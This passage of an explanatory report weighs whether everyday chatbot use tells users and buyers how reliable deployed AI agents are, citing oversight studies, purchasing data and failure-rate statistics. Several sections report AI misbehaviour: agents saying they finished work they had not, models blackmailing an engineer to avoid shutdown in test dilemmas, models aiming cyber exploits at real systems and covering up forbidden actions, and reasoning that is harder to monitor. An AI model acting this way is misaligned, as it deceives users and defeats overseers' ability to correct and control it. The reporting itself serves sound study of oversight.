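Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* is an early test of whether people put in less effort when an AI system is more accurate. It starts from a model equivalent to the rule above with d and L both set to 1. A person sees the AI's recommendation and can either follow it or make the effort to find the right answer. The person makes the effort only if the chance that the AI is wrong exceeds the cost of doing so. People therefore make the effort less often when the AI is more precise, and more of its remaining errors get through. As the AI improves, the combined accuracy of person and AI can fall at first, then rise again as the AI approaches perfection. Even when accuracy falls, the person's choice is reasonable, because skipping the effort saves more than it is expected to lose.

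Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to decide which of 44 applicants to interview for a job that required mathematics. The applicants' details came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematical skills, so the right answers were known. The recruiters received either no AI advice or advice from one of three systems chosen at random, and the instructions stated how accurate the system was. They practised on 12 applications with feedback, then judged 32 without it. The results below cover those 32 and adjust for differences between recruiters.

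| AI's accuracy | Share of advice recruiters followed | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| About 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
| About 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 19 seconds |
| Over 99% | 85% | 84.8% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the weaker system spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% system. This fits the rule, since a higher error rate makes checking more worthwhile. The evidence that better AI led to worse decisions is much weaker. The one-point difference in accuracy could easily be chance (p = .52). A second measure, which also counted recruiters' confidence in each decision, showed a clearer advantage for the weaker system, but the result was only borderline significant.

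Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the better system would have been right 85% of the time on its own. The recruiters who used it must have overruled good advice more often than bad advice, so they would have done better to follow its advice every time. Collins also notes that the instructions described the two systems in different words as well as different numbers. For instance, one had performed "well" and the other "very well". Either difference could have affected how hard people worked. Collins is more confident that the results for time and effort would replicate.

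The recruiters' mistakes expose a gap in the simple rule, which assumes that checking never turns a right answer into a wrong one. If a check does so with probability f, and that error also costs L, checking pays only when

c + (1 − p) × f × L < p × d × L

With the officer's figures and a true error rate of 10%, the benefit of a check is $16. If she wrongly overturned one in ten correct answers, those mistakes would cost $18 per check, which exceeds the benefit even before counting her time. She is unlikely to do this when checking a notice period, which she can read in the contract, but much more likely to do it when judging whether a clause is unusual.

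The recruiters' pay may also have affected their effort. They earned $40.25 an hour on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. If the bonus rose evenly with accuracy, each of the 32 decisions was worth at most 63 cents, while ten seconds of a recruiter's time was worth 11 cents. Spending ten more seconds on a decision would have paid off only if it raised the chance of a right answer by about 18 percentage points. Skimming was reasonable by that standard, and recruiters who took longer presumably cared about more than the bonus.

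Dell'Acqua also compared recruiters who had used AI advice in recruiting before with those who hadn't. With the 75% system, experienced users spent 16 seconds longer per application than similar recruiters without AI, while the others spent 7 seconds longer. Experienced users' accuracy also rose more, by 4.6 points against 1.9. With the near-perfect system, experienced users gained less than the others, apparently because they overruled it more. Only 47 recruiters in the analysis had this experience, and they were spread over four groups, so the figures are rough. They are still evidence against the idea that experience with AI simply makes people check less.

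### How Claude Code users change with experience

An AI agent takes actions through tools, such as running code or sending messages. Checking an agent involves more choices than checking a chatbot's answer, because a user can approve each action in advance, watch and interrupt, or review the result afterwards. The default setting in Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, long required users to approve each action, but they could choose to auto-approve, which lets the agent act without permission each time.

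Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that more experienced users auto-approved the agent's actions more often and also interrupted it more often, based on records of people who had signed up since 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions auto-approved everything in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn is the work it does in response to one message), compared with around 9% for more experienced users.

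One reading is that people check less as they get used to the agent. Someone who auto-approves actions can leave the room, and may return to find that the agent has deleted a file. Even at the higher interruption rate, users let 91% of turns run, and the records don't show whether they were watching. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stresses that experienced users gave the agent more freedom but did not intervene much more often.

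Anthropic prefers the other reading, that people change how they check. Approving every step of a long task takes a lot of attention, and most steps are harmless. An experienced user may do better to watch the work as a whole and step in when it goes wrong. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) supports the broader idea that approval is only one part of supervision. The developers in that study oversaw agents from configuration and planning through to later verification.

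The rise in interruptions only weakly supports this second reading. A user who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing a request, so she has less need to interrupt. If a turn produces three requests and she refuses 3% of them, the average rate Anthropic later reported, she will refuse at least one request in about 9% of turns. If refusals don't count as interruptions, a user who stops approving by hand and goes from interrupting 5% of turns to 9% may be stepping in less often overall.

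Many interruptions also had nothing to do with catching errors. In a sample of 500,000, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). Others interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), or because they had already received enough help (7%). Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input whether or not users are watching the agent more closely.

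Nor do the figures show that individual users changed. People who distrust the agent may stop using it. Suppose that 20 of every 100 new users always auto-approve and 80 never do. If 50 of the cautious 80 leave before their 750th session, 20 of the remaining 50 auto-approve, which is 40%, although nobody has changed. The users who stayed were also unusual. Reaching 750 sessions in the five months between 19 September and the study's publication takes about five sessions a day, weekends included. (People leaving out of distrust would not easily explain the rise in interruptions, since they would probably have interrupted more than most.)

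The agent doesn't work alone by default, so new users who want it to must first find the setting. Some of the increase may therefore reflect people learning how the product works rather than coming to trust it. Anthropic acknowledges this, but it has a commercial interest in showing that people can safely give its agent more freedom, and outsiders can't inspect the records.

### What later records add

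Later figures from Anthropic make manual approval look weaker. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them before starting work. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off. The 97% approval rate may be sensible if nearly all the requests are harmless, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that repeated requests cause "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve.

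To measure this, the company paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. People who click through quickly may reach their fiftieth request sooner, so fatigue may not explain the whole drop.

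These percentages are estimates of d in the rule. Suppose reading a request takes 10 cents' worth of time and a dangerous command would cost $1,000. If d is 17%, reading is worthwhile when more than one command in 1,700 is dangerous. If d is 5%, it is worthwhile only when more than one in 500 is dangerous. A tired user gains so little from each glance that skipping it can be sensible, even when a careful look would have been well worth the time.

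The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a dangerous command could not harm their own work. Developers protecting their own projects may catch more. Anthropic was also arguing for a new default, in which an automated check reviews each action. That check blocked 89% of the same commands. The default took effect for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, so later rates of auto-approval will be a weaker measure of what users choose for themselves.

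*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside the company, collected almost 18,000 sessions, most of them with Claude Code, from developers who agreed to share them. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in another 45.7%, for example by correcting its work or reporting a failure. Most visible correction therefore happened after the agent had finished a turn, so counting only interruptions would leave it out.

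Over eight months, sessions in which the agent wrote virtually all the code that users kept grew from under 20% to over 50% of the total. Users in those sessions kept 65% of the agent's lines, compared with 56% when they wrote some of the code themselves. Baumann and colleagues say the higher rate could reflect either better output or less scrutiny. Better output alone seems an unlikely explanation, because the agent-written code also introduced about 3.2 times as many security vulnerabilities per line as the jointly written code.

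The loss from a missed error, L, is also uncertain. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions, including some from SWE-chat, and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to what an agent had done. About 90% took up the developer's effort or reduced their trust but did no irreversible damage. This suggests that L is small in most cases and supports checking routine steps less closely. But the average loss can depend on rare disasters. If 99 errors cost $10 each and one costs $10,000, the average is about $110, but a user who has seen only the $10 errors will estimate L at $10.

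The episodes include only errors that developers noticed and objected to. In 23% of them, the agent misreported its own work, for example by saying that it had finished when it hadn't. This share grew over time even as problems became less frequent overall. A user who checks by reading the agent's summary will miss such errors.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, found little evidence that those who approve agents' actions freely are more careful in other ways, as they should be if experienced users replace step-by-step approval with better checks elsewhere. Developers who gave agents more autonomy more often approved actions without close review, and they reported no more use of safeguards. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without looking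 closely, compared with 67% of the others. Reviewing the code can't fully replace approving actions, because an agent that reads a password file may leave no trace in the code. Most developers (57%) said they watched the agent and intervened when needed, but only 20% said they logged or audited its actions.

Under the rule, developers should check more when an error would do more harm. But those working on safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more than others did, for six of seven kinds of action. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents were also more likely to approve actions without close review (70%, against 43% of those who knew of none). Wu and colleagues suggest that heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more freely, but the difference remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used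 agents.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found more sensitivity to risk. Of 107 software practitioners, 77% said they looked more carefully at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. About a third said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, a change that the Claude Code records suggested but could not confirm. 31% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects, so at least some people don't simply bring their habits from home. Both surveys relied on self-reports, and people may not notice how quickly they click "approve".

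More delegation can also reflect greater skill. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) studied about 400,000 sessions. One message from a user who seemed expert in the task led the agent to take about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice, and sessions with expert users succeeded more often. However, an AI model judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and it counted what users asked the agent to verify as a sign of expertise. The experts may therefore have succeeded partly because they checked better while delegating more.

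OpenAI's records suggest that checking each step of an agent's work is becoming less practical. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that more than 10% of users of OpenAI's agent Codex ran at least three agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. The study's measures of intensive use, such as output, running time and task length, don't show whether anyone checked the results.

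Nearly all these records concern software, where a developer can often run a program to see whether it works. Anthropic expects the move away from approving each step to be slower, or to take a different form, in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. The officer, for example, might need to spend $100 worth of time reading the contract to find a clause that the chatbot left out. If she would find it 80% of the time and missing it would cost $200, reading is worthwhile only if more than 62.5% of the chatbot's lists are incomplete. If the missing clause is an automatic price increase that would cost $5,000, reading is worthwhile if more than 2.5% of the lists are incomplete.

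## How familiarity affects what organisations buy

The contracts officer's company has to decide to buy the chatbot before she can decide how carefully to check its summaries. The finance director is relying on advice from the officer's manager, who knows the chatbot mostly from using it at home. The fourth link in the chain concerns whether such experience makes a company more likely to buy a product, and whether it replaces questions the company would otherwise have asked.

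### Where familiarity can enter a purchase

A software purchase like this one usually goes through five steps. Staff ask for a product, a small group tries it in a pilot, security and legal specialists review it, the company and the vendor agree a contract, and the company rolls the product out to everyone who needs it.

Familiarity can affect a purchase from the start, because people ask for products they know. If half of a legal department asks for ChatGPT by name, the manager may start with ChatGPT and never write down what the department needs. A written list would probably begin with finding every unusual clause in a contract, which might lead to a specialised contract tool that nobody has at home. Where staff already use personal accounts without approval, the company may also buy the same product mainly to bring that use under its control.

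Familiarity can affect who takes part in the pilot. Suppose 20 of the department's 200 staff volunteer, mostly because they already like the product, and 18 of them use it every week. The manager might expect 90% of the department to use it weekly, but if only 40% of the other 180 would, the true figure is 45%. A short pilot can also favour the familiar product over a rival that takes a few weeks to learn, even if the rival would be better after that.

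The security and legal review covers things people learn very little about from private use, such as where the vendor stores documents, how long it keeps them and who pays if it loses them. These can differ between the consumer and business versions of the same product. Nirschl and colleagues found that even people who use ChatGPT for work tend to know little about how it handles their data. Familiarity does harm here if the manager presses the reviewers to hurry because everyone already uses the product.

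Once staff strongly prefer one product, the company is in a weaker position to negotiate its price. Suppose the familiar product costs $30 per person per month and an equally good rival costs $20. For 200 people, the difference is $24,000 a year. Paying it may still be sensible for a year, because switching costs money too. If each person needed three hours to learn the rival and staff time costs $40 an hour, switching would also cost $24,000, but only once.

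Familiarity probably helps most at rollout, since staff who know the product need less training and are more likely to use it. But using a chatbot at home doesn't teach them which clauses the company always refuses or which documents must stay out of the system, so they still need some training even if everyone already knows the product.

### What OpenAI says about its consumer users

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has said several times that its consumer business helps it sell to companies. In November, OpenAI's *1 million business customers* (2025) said that because more than 800 million weekly users already knew ChatGPT, "pilots are shorter and rollouts face less friction". It also reported that customers held more than 7 million ChatGPT for Work seats (licences for one person each), 40% more than two months earlier. In December, OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) called consumer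 adoption a "powerful flywheel" for use at work. The following April, in *The next phase of enterprise AI*, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Dresser (2026), described the ability to bridge personal and professional use as one of the company's "biggest advantages".

This is plausible, since someone who uses ChatGPT at home already knows how to work it. But growth in seats is poor evidence for the claim, because better models or more salespeople could have produced the same growth. OpenAI published no comparison with these statements. A useful one would show whether pilots were shorter at companies where most staff already used ChatGPT than at companies where few did. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the claim, which suggests to customers that ChatGPT will be easy to introduce and to investors that its consumer audience will bring in business revenue.

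Even if pilots are shorter, that isn't always good for the buyer. A pilot teaches staff to use the product, and it also shows the company how well the product does the company's own work. Familiarity speeds up only the teaching. Suppose 2% of the chatbot's contract summaries contain a serious error, and someone compares every summary in the pilot with the contract. The chance of finding at least one serious error in n summaries is

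1 − 0.98ⁿ

which is 87% for 100 summaries and 64% for 50. If the company halves the pilot because nobody needs lessons, the chance that it signs the contract without having seen such an error rises from 13% to 36%.

### Consumer popularity and business spending

If familiarity decided which products companies bought, business spending would follow consumer popularity. OpenAI's claim is mainly about how quickly companies adopt ChatGPT, so it could be true even if those companies spend more on other products. Still, vendors' market shares are the best available evidence from outside OpenAI.

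ChatGPT is the favourite for personal use. *Employees Say Claude Is the AI They Can’t Work Without* reports a 2026 survey by PYMNTS, a business news and research company. For each kind of personal task, from writing to travel planning, 37% to 44% of users named ChatGPT as the most helpful product, more than named any competitor. ChatGPT also led at work, where 73% of AI users used it and 21% used Claude.

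Payment data from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment, show a different pattern. Ramp counts a business as a vendor's customer in any month when it pays that vendor. According to Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, Anthropic, which makes Claude, overtook OpenAI for the first time in April 2026, when 34.4% of businesses paid Anthropic and 32.3% paid OpenAI. Ramp's lead economist reports that the figures were 44.8% and 40.6% by October (Kharazian, 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*).

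The investment firm Menlo Ventures (2026), in *2026*, estimates that Anthropic has a much bigger lead in API spending, what companies pay to connect AI models to their own software. By contrast, Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports a survey by the news site VentureBeat in which 162 organisations named their main platform for running AI agents. Three times as many chose OpenAI as Anthropic.

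| Measure | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who use AI at work and use this vendor's chatbot, 2026 (PYMNTS) | 73% | 55% | 47% | 21% |
| US businesses on Ramp paying the vendor, October 2026 (Kharazian) | 40.6% | – | – | 44.8% |
| Share of businesses' API spending, 2026 (Menlo Ventures) | 31% | 9% | – | 55% |
| Organisations' main platform for agents, August 2026 (Marshall) | 33% | 24% | – | 11% |

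More businesses pay Anthropic than OpenAI, yet few workers use Claude. Both can be true because one measure counts businesses and the other counts people. A firm of 100 people might pay $25 a month for each of 60 ChatGPT seats, and $500 a month for each of ten engineers who write code with Claude. Six times as many of its people would use ChatGPT as Claude, but the firm would count as one paying business for each vendor, and it would spend $5,000 a month with Anthropic and $1,500 with OpenAI.

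Actual spending is similarly lopsided. Kharazian found that engineering teams accounted for 72% of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department, and that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. Menlo Ventures estimates that businesses spend $34.0 billion a year on AI coding products and $25.0 billion on chatbots. An engineer learns little about which product writes the best code from planning holidays with ChatGPT, so familiarity from home should matter less for coding tools than for chatbots. None of the measures in the table separates out licences for general-purpose chatbots, where familiarity should matter most.

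Changes over time also suggest that familiarity doesn't determine which vendor companies choose. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in November and 900 million in April. Yet over the year to April, the share of businesses on Ramp that paid OpenAI barely rose, while the share that paid Anthropic quadrupled. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) adds that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another vendor, and that 52% of businesses using either company used both.

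Ramp's records leave out personal accounts, which complicates this comparison. A company whose staff already use ChatGPT on their own accounts may see less reason to pay for it. Familiarity could then hold back OpenAI's business sales while increasing ChatGPT use at work.

One vendor's recent growth fits OpenAI's claim better. The share of businesses on Ramp that paid SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in October. Kharazian credits the company's coding product and also believes a popular consumer agent is driving business adoption. The figures can't separate the effects of the two.

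All of these sources have weaknesses. Ramp's customers aren't typical American businesses. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9% of them paid for AI in September, whereas a nationally representative Census Bureau survey found in the spring that 19.8% of businesses had used AI in the previous two weeks. Marshall points out that Ramp also misses large companies that pay through other systems, and that a payment can't show whether a company is trying a product or building on it. The VentureBeat survey found that 69% of organisations that used OpenAI's agent platform made it their main one, compared with 38% for Anthropic's, but its sample changed each time and the leading company changed in almost every wave (Microsoft in spring, Anthropic in June, Microsoft in July and OpenAI in August).

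Menlo Ventures invests in Anthropic, and the web page that carries its report includes a message congratulating Anthropic on its stock market listing. The report draws on a September survey of nearly 400 US decision makers, according to an article in a Chinese business newspaper (岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*). Anthropic also leads in Ramp's payment records, though by much less, so the ranking doesn't depend entirely on an investor's estimate.

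Business spending on AI thus doesn't simply follow consumer popularity. Familiarity is therefore unlikely to decide most of that spending, but it could still affect purchases of ordinary chatbot licences, such as those the contracts department is considering.

### Existing suppliers, prices and government offers

Chatbots can also enter a company through software it already uses. Microsoft's Copilot reaches 47% of people who use AI at work, which PYMNTS attributes largely to Microsoft's building it into such software. Korst and Puntoni (2025), in *Accountable Acceleration*, surveyed about 800 senior decision makers at large US companies in June and July 2025. Among those whose organisations used Copilot, 72% said the employer paid for it, compared with 62% for ChatGPT and 54% for Claude. Apart from ChatGPT, the chatbots that employers most often paid for came from the leading cloud providers.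 These buyers may have preferred a supplier they knew, but from earlier contracts rather than private chatbot use.

Price also affects what organisations buy. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* describes businesses that set cheaper models as the company-wide default because they consider them good enough. The average price of processing a million tokens, the pieces of text that vendors charge for, fell by 41% between March and September 2026. When someone else sets the default to save money, the model an employee prefers at home has no influence on that choice.

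In the public sector, vendors have almost removed price as an obstacle. The US General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, announced in August 2025 that any agency could buy a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for $1. Anthropic offered Claude at the same price within a week, and Google then offered Gemini for 47 cents per agency. At those prices, an agency might take a chatbot that none of its staff had used. Growth in federal use after August 2025 is therefore poor evidence that familiarity drives adoption.

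The offers could still help to separate the two explanations, because a price difference of 53 cents can't explain why an agency picked one product over another. If most agencies had picked ChatGPT, familiarity would be one possible reason, along with features, security approvals and existing contracts. The offers also create familiarity, because staff will have had a year to get used to the product by the time their agency has to decide whether to pay full price.

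### What decision makers know from their own use

The people who approve purchases often use AI. In Korst and Puntoni's survey, 46% of decision makers used generative AI at work every day and 82% used it at least weekly. Daily use was most common in IT (68%) and in purchasing and procurement (52%), two departments that strongly influence what a company buys. In purchasing, 39% called themselves experts, up from 25% a year earlier. But the question combined knowledge and familiarity, so a buyer could have answered "expert" just because they used AI every day.

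*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a broader survey, found lighter use. It covered senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. More than two thirds used AI in a typical working week, but they averaged only an hour and a half, or about 18 minutes a day. Chief executives were more likely to use it than chief financial officers. Many executives' familiarity with AI may therefore amount to a few emails and summaries a day.

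In Korst and Puntoni's survey, 84% of executives who regularly used generative AI themselves said their organisation was adopting it more quickly than others, compared with 23% of those who used it less than weekly. This may be because executives who like AI push their companies to buy it. But the infrequent users also reported tighter restrictions at work, so in some cases the company's caution may have limited the executive's use. Respondents may also have overstated how quickly their employers were adopting AI, since 73% thought their organisation was quicker than others.

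Seniority also affects how people see the results. Among vice presidents and above, 81% believed their company's AI investments were paying off, compared with 69% of middle managers, whom Korst and Puntoni consider closer to the daily effects. The people with the most power to approve a purchase may therefore view it more favourably than those who have to make it work. The next wave of the study, published as Wharton Human-AI Research's *2026 AI Adoption Report* (2026), extended the comparison to entry- and mid-level employees. These surveys covered AI at work, so they don't measure how many decision makers formed their opinions at home.

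*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) describes an experiment, published in *Harvard Business Review* in 2025, that tested how consulting a chatbot affects executives' judgement. More than 300 managers and executives looked at a chart of the chipmaker Nvidia's share price and privately forecast what the price would be in a month. The researchers randomly assigned them either to discuss it in small groups or to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone. Everyone then made a second forecast.

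People who consulted ChatGPT raised their forecasts by about $5.11 on average, while those who talked to colleagues lowered theirs by about $2.20. A month later, the revised forecasts turned out to be less accurate than the originals for ChatGPT users and more accurate for the discussion groups. ChatGPT users also became more likely to give forecasts with decimals, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence.

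The difference in optimism is the most solid result, because people were randomly assigned whom to consult. The result on accuracy depends heavily on how one share, Nvidia, performed. If its price had risen further than people first expected, the more optimistic forecasts would have been more accurate. Decimals are also a doubtful measure of confidence, since people may have copied the style of ChatGPT's figures. The version of ChatGPT in the experiment had no live market data.

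The experiment compared ways of getting advice, not people with more and less experience of ChatGPT, so it bears only indirectly on the fourth link. But it suggests a risk for the finance director, who might ask only a chatbot whether buying it would pay off and come away too optimistic. Discussing the purchase with colleagues might correct this, as it seemed to do for the share price, but it would help less if they had all formed the same good opinion of the product at home.

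### When use at work comes first

People can also become familiar with an AI product at work and then use it at home. PYMNTS's *The Enterprise Gives AI Models a Path to Consumer Loyalty* reports that 78% of employees whose employers provide an AI product also use that product outside work. PYMNTS argues that AI is spreading from institutions to consumers, whereas smartphones spread from consumers to institutions, and that business contracts therefore help vendors win private customers.

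The 78% overstates the effect of the employer's choice, because some employees would have used the same product anyway. If 70% of a company's staff already used ChatGPT at home, providing it at work could explain only 8 of the 78 percentage points. PYMNTS found that workplace exposure made little difference to personal use of ChatGPT. The difference was largest for Copilot, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity, which fewer people choose for themselves.

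This makes a manager's enthusiasm for a product harder to interpret. A manager who says the chatbot has been excellent at home may have first used it through a previous employer's licence.

### What existing users can tell a buyer

A manager who ignores what staff already know about a product wastes useful information. Over a year, dozens of private users will have given the chatbot thousands of ordinary requests, while a vendor's demonstration lasts an hour and covers tasks that the vendor picked. The users know how easy the product is to use, what annoys them about it and whether they kept using it after the novelty wore off. Those who tried it and gave up can be especially informative, though they are unlikely to volunteer for the pilot.

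Some of this knowledge is worth money. If the company pays $30 a month per seat and 70% of staff use the product, each active user costs about $43. If only 30% use it, each costs $100. Staff's existing habits are a reasonable guide to how many will use the product, so favouring the familiar one isn't necessarily careless.

Private use is much less helpful with other questions a buyer should ask.

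| Question before buying | What private use can tell the company |
|---|---|
| Will staff use it? | A good deal, if the company also asks people who are less keen |
| Is it easy to use, and does it write well? | A good deal, for similar kinds of writing |
| Is it better than its rivals? | Something, if staff have also used the rivals |
| How often does it misread supplier contracts? | Very little |
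| What happens to documents that staff upload? | Almost nothing, because business terms may differ from consumer terms |
| Do the benefits justify the price? | Something about time saved, but little about the cost of errors |

Familiarity can therefore improve or harm a purchase, depending partly on how the company uses the time it saves. If staff learn the product two weeks faster, the company can use those weeks to compare summaries with contracts, or it can sign two weeks earlier. OpenAI's statement that pilots are shorter is consistent with either choice, but a company that signs earlier will know less about the product's errors when it does.

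## What personal use does not reveal about a deployed system

Suppose the contracts officer's company has bought the chatbot and connected it to the company's contract archive and email system. It has the same name as the one on her phone and looks much the same. But the company has changed the instructions it receives, the documents it can read and the actions it can take, and it may be running a different model. These changes matter to the second link in the chain because a belief about accuracy that is correct for the chatbot she uses at home can be wrong for the one at work.

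### What changes between home and work

The table gives the main differences, with a hypothetical failure that each could cause.

| What changes | At home | At work | A failure this can cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The officer writes them herself | The company adds standing instructions to every conversation | Under orders to keep summaries to one page, the chatbot drops an automatic price increase |
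| Company data | The chatbot works from what she types or uploads | It searches the company's archive | It compares a contract with standard terms that the company replaced last year |
| Tools and permissions | It mostly writes text | It can send emails and edit files | It emails a supplier the company's notes on the highest price it would pay |
| Model version | She gets the consumer app's current model | The company has picked a cheaper or older model | It misses a clause that the chatbot on her phone would have found |
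| Length of task | She asks one question at a time | It works through 300 contracts in one run | It misreads a date format in the first contract and repeats the mistake in the other 299 |
| Other agents | She reads the answer | A second agent uses the answer to schedule payments | Neither agent compares the figures with the contract |

Years of using ChatGPT don't show an employee whether her company's page on parental leave is up to date, yet a workplace AI tool can depend heavily on such documents. *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* describes a human resources search tool that gave employees an AI-written answer with links to its sources if the company's documents covered their question well enough. Otherwise, it gave them an ordinary list of search results. The paper argues that organisations should treat those documents as part of the AI system.

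Errors on long tasks are also hard to predict from short tasks. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but still had difficulty recovering from basic errors in longer workflows. Models have improved since then, but a user who asks one question at a time would hardly notice this weakness, because she corrects the chatbot herself before asking the next question.

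Some changes make the product better. A chatbot that can read the company's standard terms should be better at spotting unusual clauses than the one on the officer's phone, so her experience at home could lead her to underrate it. The gap between home and work is also narrower for someone who lets a personal agent book and pay for flights, because that person has at least seen an AI system use tools.

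### What a clean record can show

Suppose the officer has had 1,000 chats at home and never noticed a serious failure. If every chat has the same probability p of failing, and one failure doesn't make another more or less likely, the chance of n chats in a row without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A common convention is to rule out any failure rate that would have given such a clean run less than a 5% chance. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

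p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 1,000 chats, the upper bound is 0.3%. If the company's staff and agents take a million actions with the same product, a failure rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 failures.

The bound is the highest rate that her experience can't rule out, and the true rate may be far lower or zero. But a clean record is common even when failures are not especially rare. If one use in 1,000 fails, a person who uses the chatbot 1,000 times a year has about a 37% chance of seeing no failures that year. A company with 500 such people would expect about 500 failures a year, or two every working day. Many of its staff could still truthfully tell the manager that the chatbot had not failed them that year.

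Even the 0.3% bound is too low unless her chats resemble what the chatbot does at work and she would have noticed every failure. If she notices only a fraction d of failures, the bound rises to about 3/(n × d). The count n should include only the chats that resemble the work.

| Chats at home that resemble the work | Share of failures she would notice | Highest failure rate her record can't rule out | Failures per million actions at that rate |
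|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | All | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | One in five | 1.5% | 15,000 |
| 50 | All | 6% | 60,000 |
| 50 | One in five | 30% | 300,000 |

In the last row, her year of private use rules out almost nothing that a sensible buyer would have believed. Her evidence may be even weaker than the row suggests, because similar chats aren't independent. If she has asked for 200 nearly identical packing lists, the last 199 add little to the first. And chats in which the chatbot had no access to email provide no evidence about how often it would email the wrong person.

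If all 500 employees had each had 1,000 chats without a failure, the company could pool half a million chats, and the bound would fall to six failures in a million. The company would have to ask everyone, not just enthusiasts, and it would still learn only about the kinds of task that people do at home. By the same rule, if someone compared 300 contract summaries with the originals and found no serious error, the company could rule out a serious error rate above 1% for that task, which it could not do from half a million chats about holidays.

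### Whether good behaviour in chat carries over

Besides making mistakes, an AI system can fail by doing something its developer trained it not to do, such as deceiving the user or doing more than she allowed. Developers try to prevent this through alignment training, which includes teaching a model to be honest and to refuse harmful requests. A private user who has only seen a chatbot behave well might reasonably expect the same of an agent that runs on the same model.

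Research at Anthropic suggests that a model's behavior in chat may not show how it will act when it has tools. The company had put AI models in fictional dilemmas where they worked as agents and could reach a goal by unethical means. Some of them blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that the company's Claude 4 models sometimes did such things largely because of gaps in their alignment training. Nearly all the relevant training had consisted of ordinary chats without tools. That had been enough when people mostly chatted with the models, but it wasn't enough once the models could act through tools.

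When the researchers added descriptions of tools to the training chats, misbehaviour in the dilemmas fell substantially, even though the tools were of no use for what the user had asked. That result supports the explanation above especially well. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Companies often make a similar change by giving a workplace chatbot its own name. But this test used a single fictional scenario and an older model, so it doesn't show that renaming a chatbot affects ordinary office work.

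Good results on one test were also a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptations much like those in the test, and misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also explained its values reduced it to about 3%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from the test.

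The same research also contains the best evidence that what a model learns in chat can carry over to work with tools, at least when the training teaches reasons as well as actions. Training on chats in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma improved behaviour in the tool-using test as much as training on a set of test-like examples 28 times larger, and it improved the audit results too. But a user can't tell from a pleasant conversation whether the model had that kind of training.

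More recent models still have this problem. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, a statement from the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside the company's models, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reported that Claude and other AI systems had aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems and had tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. The team has some interest in stressing such problems, because they are the reason for its work. But admitting them doesn't help Anthropic sell its products, and the company can study its models far more closely than any customer can.

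Lindsey adds that problems are becoming harder to catch by reading a model's written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Someone used to glancing at a chatbot's reasoning at home may therefore learn less from doing the same at work.

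### From one agent to a team

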